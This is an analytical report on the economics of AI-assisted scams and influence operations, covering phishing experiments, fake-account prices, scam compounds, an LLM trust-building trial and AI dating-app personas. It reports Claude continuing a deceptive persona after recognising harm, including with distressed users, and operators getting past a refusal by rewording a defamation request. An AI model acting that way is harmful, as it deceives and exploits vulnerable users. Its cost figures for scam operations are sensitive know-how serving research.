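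AI tailoring costs so little that even a modest gain in clicks can pay off. The emails at TU Braunschweig cost about $120 for all 4,010 people, or three cents each. AI tailoring brought in 4.5 more clicks per hundred emails than a generic email did, at roughly 67 cents per extra click. Tailoring by hand brought in 18 more per hundred than the generic email but took seven minutes per email. At the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $5.47 an hour, each extra click costs about $3.50, and at the American average of $34.55 it costs about $22. The model is therefore the better choice for a gang with a long list, but a gang targeting a hundred rich people would still do better with a skilled writer, at least when the alternative is a model of this size.

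All of this depends on the emails arriving. The university had set its spam filter to let them through, so the experiment didn't test whether they would get past it.

### What fluent writing saves

The evidence that AI saves scammers money on language comes from scammers' own work. OpenAI, for example, found scammers using ChatGPT to translate. Reuters interviewed three people who had escaped or been released from forced labour in Southeast Asian scam compounds. All three had routinely used ChatGPT in the compounds to translate, play a role and answer victims' questions credibly. One of them, Duncan Okindo from Kenya, said it was the AI tool scammers use most.

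Translation needs no research into the target and saves labour on every message, including the hundreds that may follow the first. It also lets a gang start targeting people in a country whose language none of its workers speak. Tailoring helps only when the model can find information about the target.

Fluency does not necessarily make a mass email more effective. At TU Braunschweig, 3.7% of all recipients clicked in the generic email written by GPT-4o, compared with 4.1% for the one written by a person. The emails told different stories, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI adds little for criminals who already write well in the victim's language and mainly benefits those who don't.

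### How much malicious email AI writes

The best measurement comes from Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), for which researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company itself analysed unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They report that by the end of this period AI was generating 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise attacks, in which a criminal typically asks someone senior at a company to make a payment.

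Criminals don't label the emails they write with AI, so the researchers trained software to recognise AI-written text. They measured its false-positive rate by running it on emails sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, since people almost certainly wrote those. To measure how many AI-written emails the software misses, they had to generate their own examples, which may not resemble what criminals produce.

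The two kinds of error affect the result in a simple way. Let t be the true share of AI-written emails, d the share of those that the detector catches, and e the share of human emails that it flags by mistake. Then:

Flagged share = d × t + e × (1 − t)

which rearranges to

t = (flagged share − e) / (d − e)

Suppose the detector catches 90% of AI emails and wrongly flags 1% of human ones (both figures are invented). If it flags 51% of spam, the true AI-written share is about 56%. If it flags 14% of business email compromise, the true share is about 15%. With a false-positive rate of 5% instead, the spam estimate only falls to 54%, but the one for business email compromise drops to 11%, so the spam figure is more robust.

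The false-positive rate from 2022 might also be too low for 2025, if human writers have since picked up habits from AI text or used software to correct their grammar. Criminals who edit the model's text may escape detection, which would make the estimates too low. The researchers intended their estimates to be conservative. The sample consists of emails that Barracuda had detected, sent mostly to people in countries where English is widely spoken. Much spam is advertising rather than fraud, so an estimate that AI writes half of spam doesn't mean it writes half of scams.

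The content of the emails is consistent with criminals using AI mainly to improve their language. Barracuda found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, and that some were rewordings of the same message, apparently to test which version got past filters and drew more clicks. They conveyed no more urgency than human-written emails. If criminals used AI mainly to tailor messages, we would expect more of it in business email compromise than in spam, since each target is worth far more. The low figure for business email compromise is not conclusive, because many of these emails are so short that criminals need no help writing them and detectors have little text to analyze.

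Some companies make much bigger claims. Kaseya, which sells security software, says criminals now generate malicious emails with AI by default, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026). Kaseya's supporting figure comes from other industry research. AI use has probably grown since April 2025, but the Barracuda figures are safer to rely on because the researchers explained how they checked for errors.

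### From a click to a loss

No one in these experiments lost money, and the researchers did not measure how many of those who clicked would have. Heiding and colleagues needed that rate to estimate profits but found no credible figure for fraud, so they used one from marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks on legitimate sites lead to a sale or similar result. They used 0.6% and 7.9% as the low and high rates and assumed that each successful fraud earned $136.

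The estimated profit depends heavily on which rate and wages are used. At the high rate and Russian wages, automated phishing earns $339 an hour, compared with $6 for the human expert's method. Claims that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable are based on this gap. At the low rate and American wages, the automated method loses $11 an hour. To recover the cost of building the tool, a criminal must target between 2,859 and 54,123 people, depending on the assumptions. None of these estimates includes turning a click into money, which is most of the work in many scams.

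The calculation also assumes that people who click are equally likely to pay whichever email they received. That is doubtful, because the additional clicks on a more convincing email may come mainly from people who become suspicious later. At the median rate, a thousand control emails would produce 2.7 payments and a thousand automated ones 12.6, or 4.7 times as many. If the additional people who clicked were only a quarter as likely to pay, the automated emails would produce 5.2 payments, less than twice as many as the control emails.

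Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician and one of the volunteers in California, clicked on an email about discounts for older people. Afterwards he couldn't explain why, since he didn't need a discount. He had also fallen for a real phishing email about a parcel and entered his credit card details, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. An experiment that counts clicks would record both emails as successes for the scammer, although he lost nothing either time.

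How much a click matters depends on the crime. One employee who clicks and enters a password may be enough for a criminal to break into a company's network. A romance scam often starts without a link and needs the target to reply and keep replying. In business email compromise, the criminal may just ask for a transfer, and a single payment can be worth more than thousands of clicks. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, gives $61,732 as the average amount requested in such attempts that quarter.

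Data on break-ins have so far shown little effect from AI. Verizon's 2025 report, which covered more than 22,000 security incidents, found that the amount of AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled in a year while the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed stable, according to CIO Dive. The 2026 edition still found no measurable rise in success, according to Mimecast, an email security company that expects one later. The rate may have stayed flat because criminals mostly used AI to replace text they could already write or pay for, or because AI made the emails more persuasive while companies' defences improved just as fast.

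## Accounts, phone numbers and advertisements that carry the message

The test emails at TU Braunschweig reached people because the university let them past its spam filter. Criminals don't get that help, so to reach strangers they need an account that the platform hasn't banned, a phone number, an advertising slot or, for a fake app, an app store listing. Influence operations need most of the same things. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* therefore lists infrastructure providers separately from the scammers among the actors in text-message scams.

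The more messages an account sends before the platform bans it, the less it adds to the cost of each one. If an account costs $a and sends n messages, delivery costs $a / n per message. A $1 account that sends 20 messages adds five cents to each, which is what the gang in the worked example paid per contact. If the platform bans each account after four messages, delivery costs 25 cents per message, and contacting 100,000 people costs $25,000 instead of $5,000.

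A language model can't lower the price of an account or phone number, but it might increase how many messages each one can send before it is blocked, by varying the wording so that the messages look less like spam. Some scam compounds have started to generate different versions of the "wrong number" opener. This was still uncommon in the interviews by Gressel and colleagues, where fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders asked about AI described any automation pilots.

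### The price of a fake account

Most platforms ask new users for a phone number and text a code to it, to tie each account to a real phone. Vendors get around this check by receiving the code on a number they control and passing it to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

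The index uses the vendors' own listed prices. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the researchers found 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic, and use four of them at any one time. These are some of the averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country (across platforms) | Price per verification | Platform (worldwide) | Price per verification |
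|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, said in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) that "the costs are absolutely trivial." At these prices, a thousand verifications on X cost $100.

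The list price does not include the cost of failed attempts. The researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as business phone service numbers, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. If a buyer pays the average American price of 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, a working account costs $1.24 from the first provider and at most 29 cents from the second. That account is still new, with no history, and the platform may soon ban it.

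Verification is expensive in Japan and Australia because of the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. This makes people there harder to target, but only on some platforms. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to a visible phone number, so a foreign number may reveal that the sender is foreign. On Facebook, as Roozenbeek points out, an account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. Someone who wants to deceive Japanese Facebook users can therefore buy an account registered in a country where verification is cheaper.

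The same difference between platforms appears before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They think prices rose because influence operations were buying local numbers. That would fit the pattern, but prices don't show who the buyers were, and some may have been scammers or ordinary political marketers. The increase is also too small to stop a campaign, since at 15 cents more per WhatsApp account, a thousand accounts cost an extra $150.

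Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers in romance-baiting scams often set up dating and social media profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100, at least 700 times the price of verifying an Instagram account by phone. One former worker described using purchased identities to register accounts and then adding "clients". Gangs probably pay this much because a romance-baiting profile has to survive closer checks and last longer than an account that sends spam. A gang that keeps $8,000 from each victim, like the one in the worked example, can recover the price of its $100 identities if one profile in 80 leads to a payment, not counting labour. Workers also try to move promising targets to encrypted apps, where the original platform can no longer see the conversation.

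### A farm with 40,000 SIM cards

The vendors need equipment to hold all these numbers, such as SIM boxes, which connect many SIM cards to the mobile network at once. In October 2025, police in Austria, Estonia and Latvia, supported by Europol, broke up one large supplier. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together across borders, reported in *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) that police made seven arrests and seized five servers, 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 SIM cards, an average of about 33 cards per box.

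The network rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries, and criminals used its infrastructure to create close to 50 million fake accounts, or about 1,250 for each SIM card seized. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says one card can serve hundreds of platforms. The network presumably also replaced its cards from time to time.

Its customers ran different kinds of scams. Some posed as buyers of second-hand goods and sent the sellers links to fake payment sites. Others messaged parents on WhatsApp, pretending to be a son or daughter with a new phone and an emergency, or called Russian speakers and posed as police officers. Fake shops listed the rented numbers as their contact details. A language model could have helped write the WhatsApp messages but couldn't have supplied the phone numbers.

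Investigators linked the network to more than 3,200 fraud cases, with losses of about $5.3 million in Austria and $490,000 in Latvia, according to the security news site CyberScoop. These losses average roughly 12 cents per fake account, close to what a verification costs on many platforms. The true harm must be larger, because the figure covers only known cases in two countries. Still, the low average suggests that most of the accounts were never used to take money from anyone, perhaps because platforms banned them or buyers wanted them for spam or fake popularity.

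It is hard to say how much a seizure like this reduces fraud, because buyers can switch vendors and vendors can change what they sell. After Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, vendors suspended Russian numbers from September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

### Buying advertisements from the platform

Scammers can also pay a platform to deliver the lure, as the "Date Bait" gang did. The best evidence on scam advertising concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters' prize-winning articles, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, draw on Meta's internal documents.

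In November 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had projected it would earn about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams, illegal gambling, banned medical products and other banned goods. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion ads a day in the narrower category of "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. If both figures are right, advertisers paid around $1.30 for every thousand times an ad appeared.

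Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" and called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true number was lower but did not provide it. He also said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025 and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall in reports could mean that there were fewer scams or that users had given up on reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

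According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the estimates were accurate, nine in ten advertisers rated at 90% were fraudsters, and they could keep advertising. Meta charged suspected advertisers below the 95% threshold more in its ad auctions, a policy it called "penalty bids".

A higher price does little to deter a profitable scam. If contact costs doubled for the gang in the worked example, its profit would fall only from $85,000 to $80,000, and those costs would have to rise 18-fold to eliminate the profit. The policy can still reduce the number of scam ads, because bidders who have to pay more win fewer auctions. Stone said tests showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in ad revenue.

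Horwitz also tested how easily a scammer could buy ads. He asked three agencies to run ads that promised a 10% weekly return, and told them he didn't intend to follow Meta's rules. Each set up an account within hours for $30 or less, plus a commission. The accounts came from large Chinese agencies whose ads Meta doesn't take down until a person has reviewed them. The ads reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries. If Horwitz spent the $300 he had planned, he paid about two cents per person and $10 per inquiry, including the sign-up fees but not the commission. He could not target the ads at Taiwan or Singapore, where advertisers have to prove who they are.

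During the test, Meta's own software offered Horwitz ten variants of his ad, with AI-generated people and new text about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck". It also offered to test them all and spend his money on the most successful. He declined. A scammer who accepted would get copywriting, design and market research from Meta. These tools should make the ad more effective, but the scammer would still have to pay Meta for the advertising space.

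Sellers offer similar accounts for other platforms. *SecuritySnack*, research on account sellers by the security company DomainTools, found Google advertising accounts priced from £5 to €300. The sellers promised "high trust", meaning Google would be less suspicious of the ads.

Meta's experience with Chinese advertising suggests that the platform's decisions matter more than the cost of making ads. In 2024, ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content brought in about 19% of Meta's revenue from China. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Generative AI was improving throughout this period, so it can't explain why the share first fell by half. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to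 redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first American state to sue Meta over scams (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers, and that a banned advertiser can return with just a new email address or phone number. If so, a ban costs the advertiser little more than the price of a verification. In an earlier case, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

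### Software for running many accounts

Once an operator has hundreds of accounts, somebody has to log in to them, post, answer messages and remember who said what. AI saves labour here. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. It found that one program manages conversations on 15 platforms from a single place, writes automatic replies and keeps track of targets so that one scammer can pass a victim to another. Gangs don't have to develop such tools themselves, because specialised groups sell them off the shelf, according to a TD Bank fraud investigator's talk reported in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026).

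According to Anthropic, the Istanbul firm sold access to similar software for politics, a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. The platform was presented as a tool against disinformation, while its documentation advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build dashboards that ran the thousand or so fake X accounts and counted the likes and views these produced for each account they were boosting. The software regularly renewed each fake account's cookies and IP address to help the account pass as genuine. Its voter targeting focused on sensitivities about race, religion and royalty.

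Claude refused some requests, including work on a document that it identified as political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued to build. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

Anthropic saw no sign of a real audience and rated the operation only Category Two. The dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify them, and the system was designed to produce artificial views. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 90,000 fake views, so buying the million requested for the prime minister would have cost about €110. The low rating may partly reflect how new the platform was. The operators registered the domain of their fake news site only in May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted up to August.

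More accounts would probably not have helped much. Anthropic gave a higher rating, Category Three, to a network of about 300 accounts that it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic used a radio station and reached Category Four. It got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. These are only three cases, but the operation with the most fake accounts spread least.

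For the Malaysia platform, AI reduced the cost of work that used to require a team of programmers. Accounts were already cheap, since a thousand verifications for X cost about $100 at the average price. Neither the cheaper programming nor the cheap accounts gave the operators an audience. A scam gang, by contrast, needs only a small share of the people it contacts to respond. If AI lets each worker handle more conversations, the gang can use more accounts and advertisements, which it will have to buy from others.

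AI can also add to the demand for phone numbers. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions registered with foreign numbers. The rise in prices before elections suggests that vendors can charge more when demand increases. If many gangs automate their conversations at the same time, part of what they save on labour may therefore go to SIM farm owners and advertising platforms.

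## Keeping up the conversation with a victim

Once someone replies to a lure, the gang has to keep them talking. In romance-baiting, this means weeks or months of daily messages and takes up more of the gang's staff than any other task. The messages are ordinary text, so an LLM could in principle write all of them. Yet in 2026 a Cambodian scam network was still recruiting people to chat, while a Chinese app studio had automated most of its chatting. The difference probably has more to do with what each business pays for labour and earns from a conversation than with how well AI can talk.

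### Who does the talking in a scam compound

The fullest account of this work comes from interviews that Gressel and colleagues held with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Besides low-level workers, the insiders included 30 people with other roles, such as team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. For safety, the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews. Two of them independently sorted the same set of interviews by theme, and their agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

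The team identified more than 500 suspected compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. A compound can house several companies, each with divisions that run particular scams. The researchers worked out who did what in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and staffing data that personnel managers confirmed. About 87% of the staff, or 260 people, found targets and won their trust. The other 40 ran the division, extracted the money, laundered it and looked after the technology.

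The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from a count of staff in this one division, including those who send first messages. It is a share of headcount, not of costs. If each of the 40 senior people cost five times as much as a low-level worker (an invented ratio), the 260 low-level workers would account for 57% of the wage bill. If software did all of their work for free, the division would still pay 43% of its original wage bill, compared with 13% if everyone cost the same.

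New workers don't need experience, because the gang gives them a persona, a playbook and scripts. A Malaysian trafficking victim in Myawaddy, Myanmar, said they mostly copied and pasted prepared dialogue, though they also had extensive training in how to give a target "emotional value". Another survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The gang chose that job because most men wouldn't ask about the details and it made her seem to have her own money.

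Workers have quotas and drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. When a target trusts the persona, the worker passes the conversation to senior staff, who handle the money. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers. Gressel and colleagues argue that this division of labour makes automation easier, since software could take over one part of the scam while people did the rest.

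### ChatGPT as a writing aid

The researchers asked more about AI from late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT every day. The 34 were not a random sample, and workers from the same compound would be expected to give the same answer. Still, since all of them reported daily use, ChatGPT is unlikely to have been rare where they worked.

Workers used AI mainly to improve the tone of their drafts, to translate, and to draft replies based on the chat so far. The languages included Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. One worker, who spoke no English, preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

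A person still had to paste the victim's message into ChatGPT and copy the answer back, so the gangs needed somebody at every keyboard. Some gangs used bots to send greetings until a target replied, or tested whether one worker could use an LLM to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported software that handled the whole trust-building phase. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than API access. Gressel and colleagues give no figures to support this.

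OpenAI's reports describe the same way of working. *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) covers accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. "Date Bait", which OpenAI described in February 2026, was a partial exception, because a chatbot and people both handled the early conversation.

In 2026, after a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned the accounts of a network in or near Poipet. Its members worked in the older way, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. They also used it to make social media advertisements offering "chatter" jobs in Poipet, with flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits included.

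The gang was advertising for more writers, which suggests it had not replaced them with software. ChatGPT may still have made each worker more productive while the gang grew, but the advertisements don't show how many victims each worker could handle. The scammers' own messages suggest that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

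### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues ran their week-long trial to find out whether software could build trust without a human operator. Volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with a person and an LLM agent, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were human and thought the study was about how people form relationships online. The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from one university's community and related networks, and used four in a pilot. Ten of the other 32 dropped out, which left 14 women and eight men from 12 countries.

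Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic. The conversation moved from food and hobbies to more personal subjects, and on the fourth day the AI persona pretended to be ill to gain sympathy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages. GPT-4o summarised each day's chat so the agent could refer back to it. Other software made the timing and style of the agent's messages more human and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

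The agent still made mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice. Volunteers readily accepted its apology for being forgetful. Some briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human.

After the week, the volunteers rated both partners on a five-point scale. The AI scored higher on every measure:

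| What the questions measured | Effect size in favour of the AI | p |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversation | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The p-value for the overall score, 0.007, is the probability of a gap at least this large if people in general trusted both partners equally. The effect size is the average gap between a volunteer's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. (The paper labels it r, the usual symbol for a correlation, but 0.637 × √22 gives a t-value of 2.99, which matches the reported p-value.) If the gaps follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.64 means that about three-quarters of people would trust the AI more than the human.

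On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) did so when the AI asked, compared with about four (18%) when the human asked.

Volunteers described the AI as a very good listener and pleasant company, and one called the chats "almost addictive". They sent it 70–80% of their messages, which is 2.3 to 4 times as many as they sent the human, although the paper reports nearly twice as many.

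### How far to trust 46% against 18%

The trust result is unlikely to be a fluke of who volunteered, but the compliance result could be. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant without reporting a test. Since every volunteer received both requests, the appropriate test (McNemar's) looks only at people who installed one app and not the other. Suppose all four who obliged the human also obliged the AI. Then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's, and the probability of such a one-sided split by chance is

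2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3%

If one of the four refused the AI, the split is seven to one and the probability rises to 7%. If all four refused it, the split is ten to four and the probability is 18%. The published percentages fit all of these cases.

The partners also recommended different apps. The AI recommended a productivity app, having mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app. The human recommended a puzzle game under a different pretext. Some volunteers may simply have found a productivity app more useful, or liked the idea of helping with a friend's project. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half of the volunteers.

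The human partners matter even more, because both results depend on them. They came from the same university and chatted as part of their regular jobs, after only six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers, who have more practice and work under threat, would probably do better. Compound workers also draft their replies with ChatGPT, so the most useful test for a gang would compare an AI alone with a person using an AI, which the trial didn't do.

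The dropouts are less of a problem, because the paper attributes them to a lack of time or interest, and a scammer loses people for those reasons too. Counting all ten as refusals lowers compliance to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human but doesn't change the ratio between them.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. People guessing at random would get 20 or more right only about once in 16,500 attempts. Gressel and colleagues suggest hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. That may explain why the answer seemed obvious afterwards, but not why so many volunteers got it right. They must have noticed real differences without concluding that one partner was an AI, so people who expect to meet AI personas online may be harder to fool than these volunteers.

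The volunteers also knew they were in a university study, which probably made the request seem safe. They had agreed to chat every day, whereas many people in a real scam stop replying after a few messages. But the volunteers were probably more used to technology than many victims are.

The trial shows that an LLM agent can keep up a friendship for a week without most people realising it is an AI, and that it can win more trust than lightly trained humans. No one has yet shown that this advantage carries over to payments. If it did, the share of replies that lead to payment in the worked example would rise from 1% to about 2.5%, and the gang's profit would rise from $85,000 to $325,000, even if conversation cost as much as before.

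### Dating apps full of AI personas

The Chinese studio with the 4,700 AI personas went much further than the compounds. Anthropic found that the studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write the personas' messages. The studio advertised the apps as fully human and targeted users in the United States. Messages and matches used up a quota, and users had to buy coins to get more.

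Over two weeks in April the personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people:

2,360,000 / 25,000 = 94 messages per person

That is about seven a day, or slightly less if there were more than 25,000 users. Each persona sent around 500 messages in the two weeks. Use probably varied widely, with many people leaving after a few messages and others writing for hours. Even so, this is far more conversation than any experiment has tested, and these people had not agreed to take part in one.

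About a quarter of the profiles a user saw belonged to real people, whom the studio paid per message, video call and social media follow. For each of their matches, a small model from another company suggested three replies, and they tapped one. These workers made the artificial profiles more believable, because a user who had seen one match on live video had less reason to doubt the others. The studio evidently still expected doubts, since its software tracked which users were beginning to suspect a bot.

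A single exchange gave Claude little sign of fraud. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion or role-play app and did not mention the payments or the false advertising. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued in character, including in some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Commercial safety filters also missed the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested them on, because friendly messages look harmless.

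Anthropic's 2026 report compares the studio to a Telegram bot from 2025 that generated dating-app messages for other scammers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists it as a romance scam bot. The bot's customers still had to run the scams themselves, whereas the studio's personas talked to users directly.

The studio's work was easier to automate than a romance-baiting gang's. A gang needs the conversation to end in a large payment, so it has to move the victim from affection to investment at the right moment. The dating apps sold the conversation itself, so a persona only had to keep the user writing. The case is therefore strong evidence that AI can keep thousands of people talking, but it leaves open whether AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings. Anthropic gives no figures for the studio's revenue or its users' losses.

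### What a message costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. A model playing a persona has to reread its instructions and the recent chat before every message, so most of the cost is for reading.

Anthropic has not said which Claude model the personas used, or how long their instructions were. Suppose the model read 3,000 tokens and wrote 50 for each message. Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026) gives prices from the month of the operation. Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of the three models it lists, cost $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written:

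(3,000 × $1 + 50 × $5) / 1,000,000 = $0.00325 per message

Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026) lists current API prices. The best available figure for human labour comes from Futurism's *Written Off*, which describes a man who played three to five personas at a time for five cents a message. He worked for a companion chat service, not a scam compound, and his customers believed they were talking to an AI.

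| Who writes the messages | Cost per message | 2.36 million messages | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, April 2026 | 0.33 cents | $7,700 | 31 cents |
| Sonnet 4.6, April 2026 | 0.98 cents | $23,000 | 92 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, current | 0.03 cents | $770 | 3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, current | 0.65 cents | $15,300 | 61 cents |
| Person at 5 cents a message | 5 cents | $118,000 | $4.72 |

On these assumptions, AI was 5 to 15 times cheaper than a person in April 2026, and the cheapest current model is about 150 times cheaper. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed length of the instructions, because Haiku 4.5 would have had to read almost 50,000 tokens (about 37,000 words) before each message to cost as much as the man in Futurism's account.

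The studio may have actually paid a quite different amount, because it got access to Claude through resellers in China, whose prices are unknown. The resellers may have added a markup, or sold access cheaply because they had paid for it with stolen cards. The studio also had to pay its gig workers and the developers who ran the system.

A romance-baiting conversation is longer. At 50 messages a day for a month, it would cost $75 at the human rate, about $5 with Haiku 4.5 and about 50 cents with Haiku 5.5, if the models still read only 3,000 tokens for each message. A model that needed to read much more of the chat history would cost more, but still less than a person.

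### Why compounds have kept their workers

These figures seem to contradict the insiders who said that trafficked labour was cheaper than AI. Much of the difference may come from when the insiders spoke and how a gang would have set up the software.

The agent in the trial was more elaborate than the one assumed above. It kept a summary of each day, reread the current day's messages, and called a model for extra tasks such as deciding whether to restart a conversation. Suppose an agent like this reads 10,000 tokens and writes 100 for every message it sends. Suppose also that a compound worker sends 60 messages an hour for 12 hours a day, every day of the month, or 21,600 messages altogether. (All of these numbers are assumptions.)

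Replacing this worker with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that wrote the agent's messages in the trial, would have cost $680 a month at Anthropic's 2025 price. Caching, a discount on text that the model has read recently, could have cut that to about $160 if it covered 90% of the reading. These estimates leave out the fee for storing the text. Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $84 with caching at Anthropic's current rate. Haiku 5.5 would cost $23 even without the discount, though a cheaper model may be less convincing.

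If a trafficked worker costs the gang $300 a month in food, lodging and guards, the insiders could have been right in 2025 about a simple setup with a good model, but they would be wrong at current prices. We can't settle this for 2025 because nobody has published what a compound spends on each worker.

A worker may also bring in money apart from the scams. One insider told Gressel and colleagues that his family had paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar. When another asked to stop scamming, his team leader said he had to pay back the large sum the company had spent to bring him to Cambodia. Compounds charge workers inflated prices for everyday things, and one man was billed for "breathing seaside air". The network in Poipet also recorded workers' debts and fines. A manager who replaced these workers with software would lose that income. The dating-app studio, by contrast, had to pay its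 workers, who were free to leave.

Whether automation is worthwhile also depends on how much each conversation earns. Romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suppose one month-long conversation in a hundred ends in a payment of $50,000. At five cents a message, the gang spends $7,500 on conversation for each victim who pays, or 15% of the payment. Even free automated conversation would leave the gang worse off if it reduced the number of payments by more than 15%. The trial suggests that a good agent wouldn't reduce them, but a manager with a profitable routine might not want to take the risk. The studio, by contrast, lost little when a persona made a mistake, and it could hardly spend $4.72 on every user if many bought few coins or none.

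The insiders may also not have known what API access costs. Most were low-level workers who probably had no reason to see a bill, although the researchers also interviewed AI specialists. Managers may have been thinking of the whole cost of automation, including hiring programmers and replacing accounts that AI companies ban.

Gressel and colleagues expect gangs to automate the trust-building phase eventually but keep people for the final extraction of money, which managers consider too important to leave to software. They expect this shift because AI prices are falling, gangs compete with each other, and software doesn't need a building full of people that police can raid. Prices have already fallen a long way since the interviews. If the researchers are right, automation should spread first among new gangs, which don't already have dormitories and indebted workers.

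## Forged voices, faces and documents

In many scams, someone eventually asks for proof of identity. A woman who has chatted for weeks with a man she has never met may want a video call, a clerk may want to hear from a manager before sending a large payment, and a bank may want a photo of an identity card and a live picture of the person opening the account. Fluent text doesn't satisfy any of these requests, so scammers used to need a convincing accomplice, a good forger or an excuse. AI can now produce the voice, the face and the card, but how much this helps a scammer depends on who is checking and how.

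### What a forgery is made from

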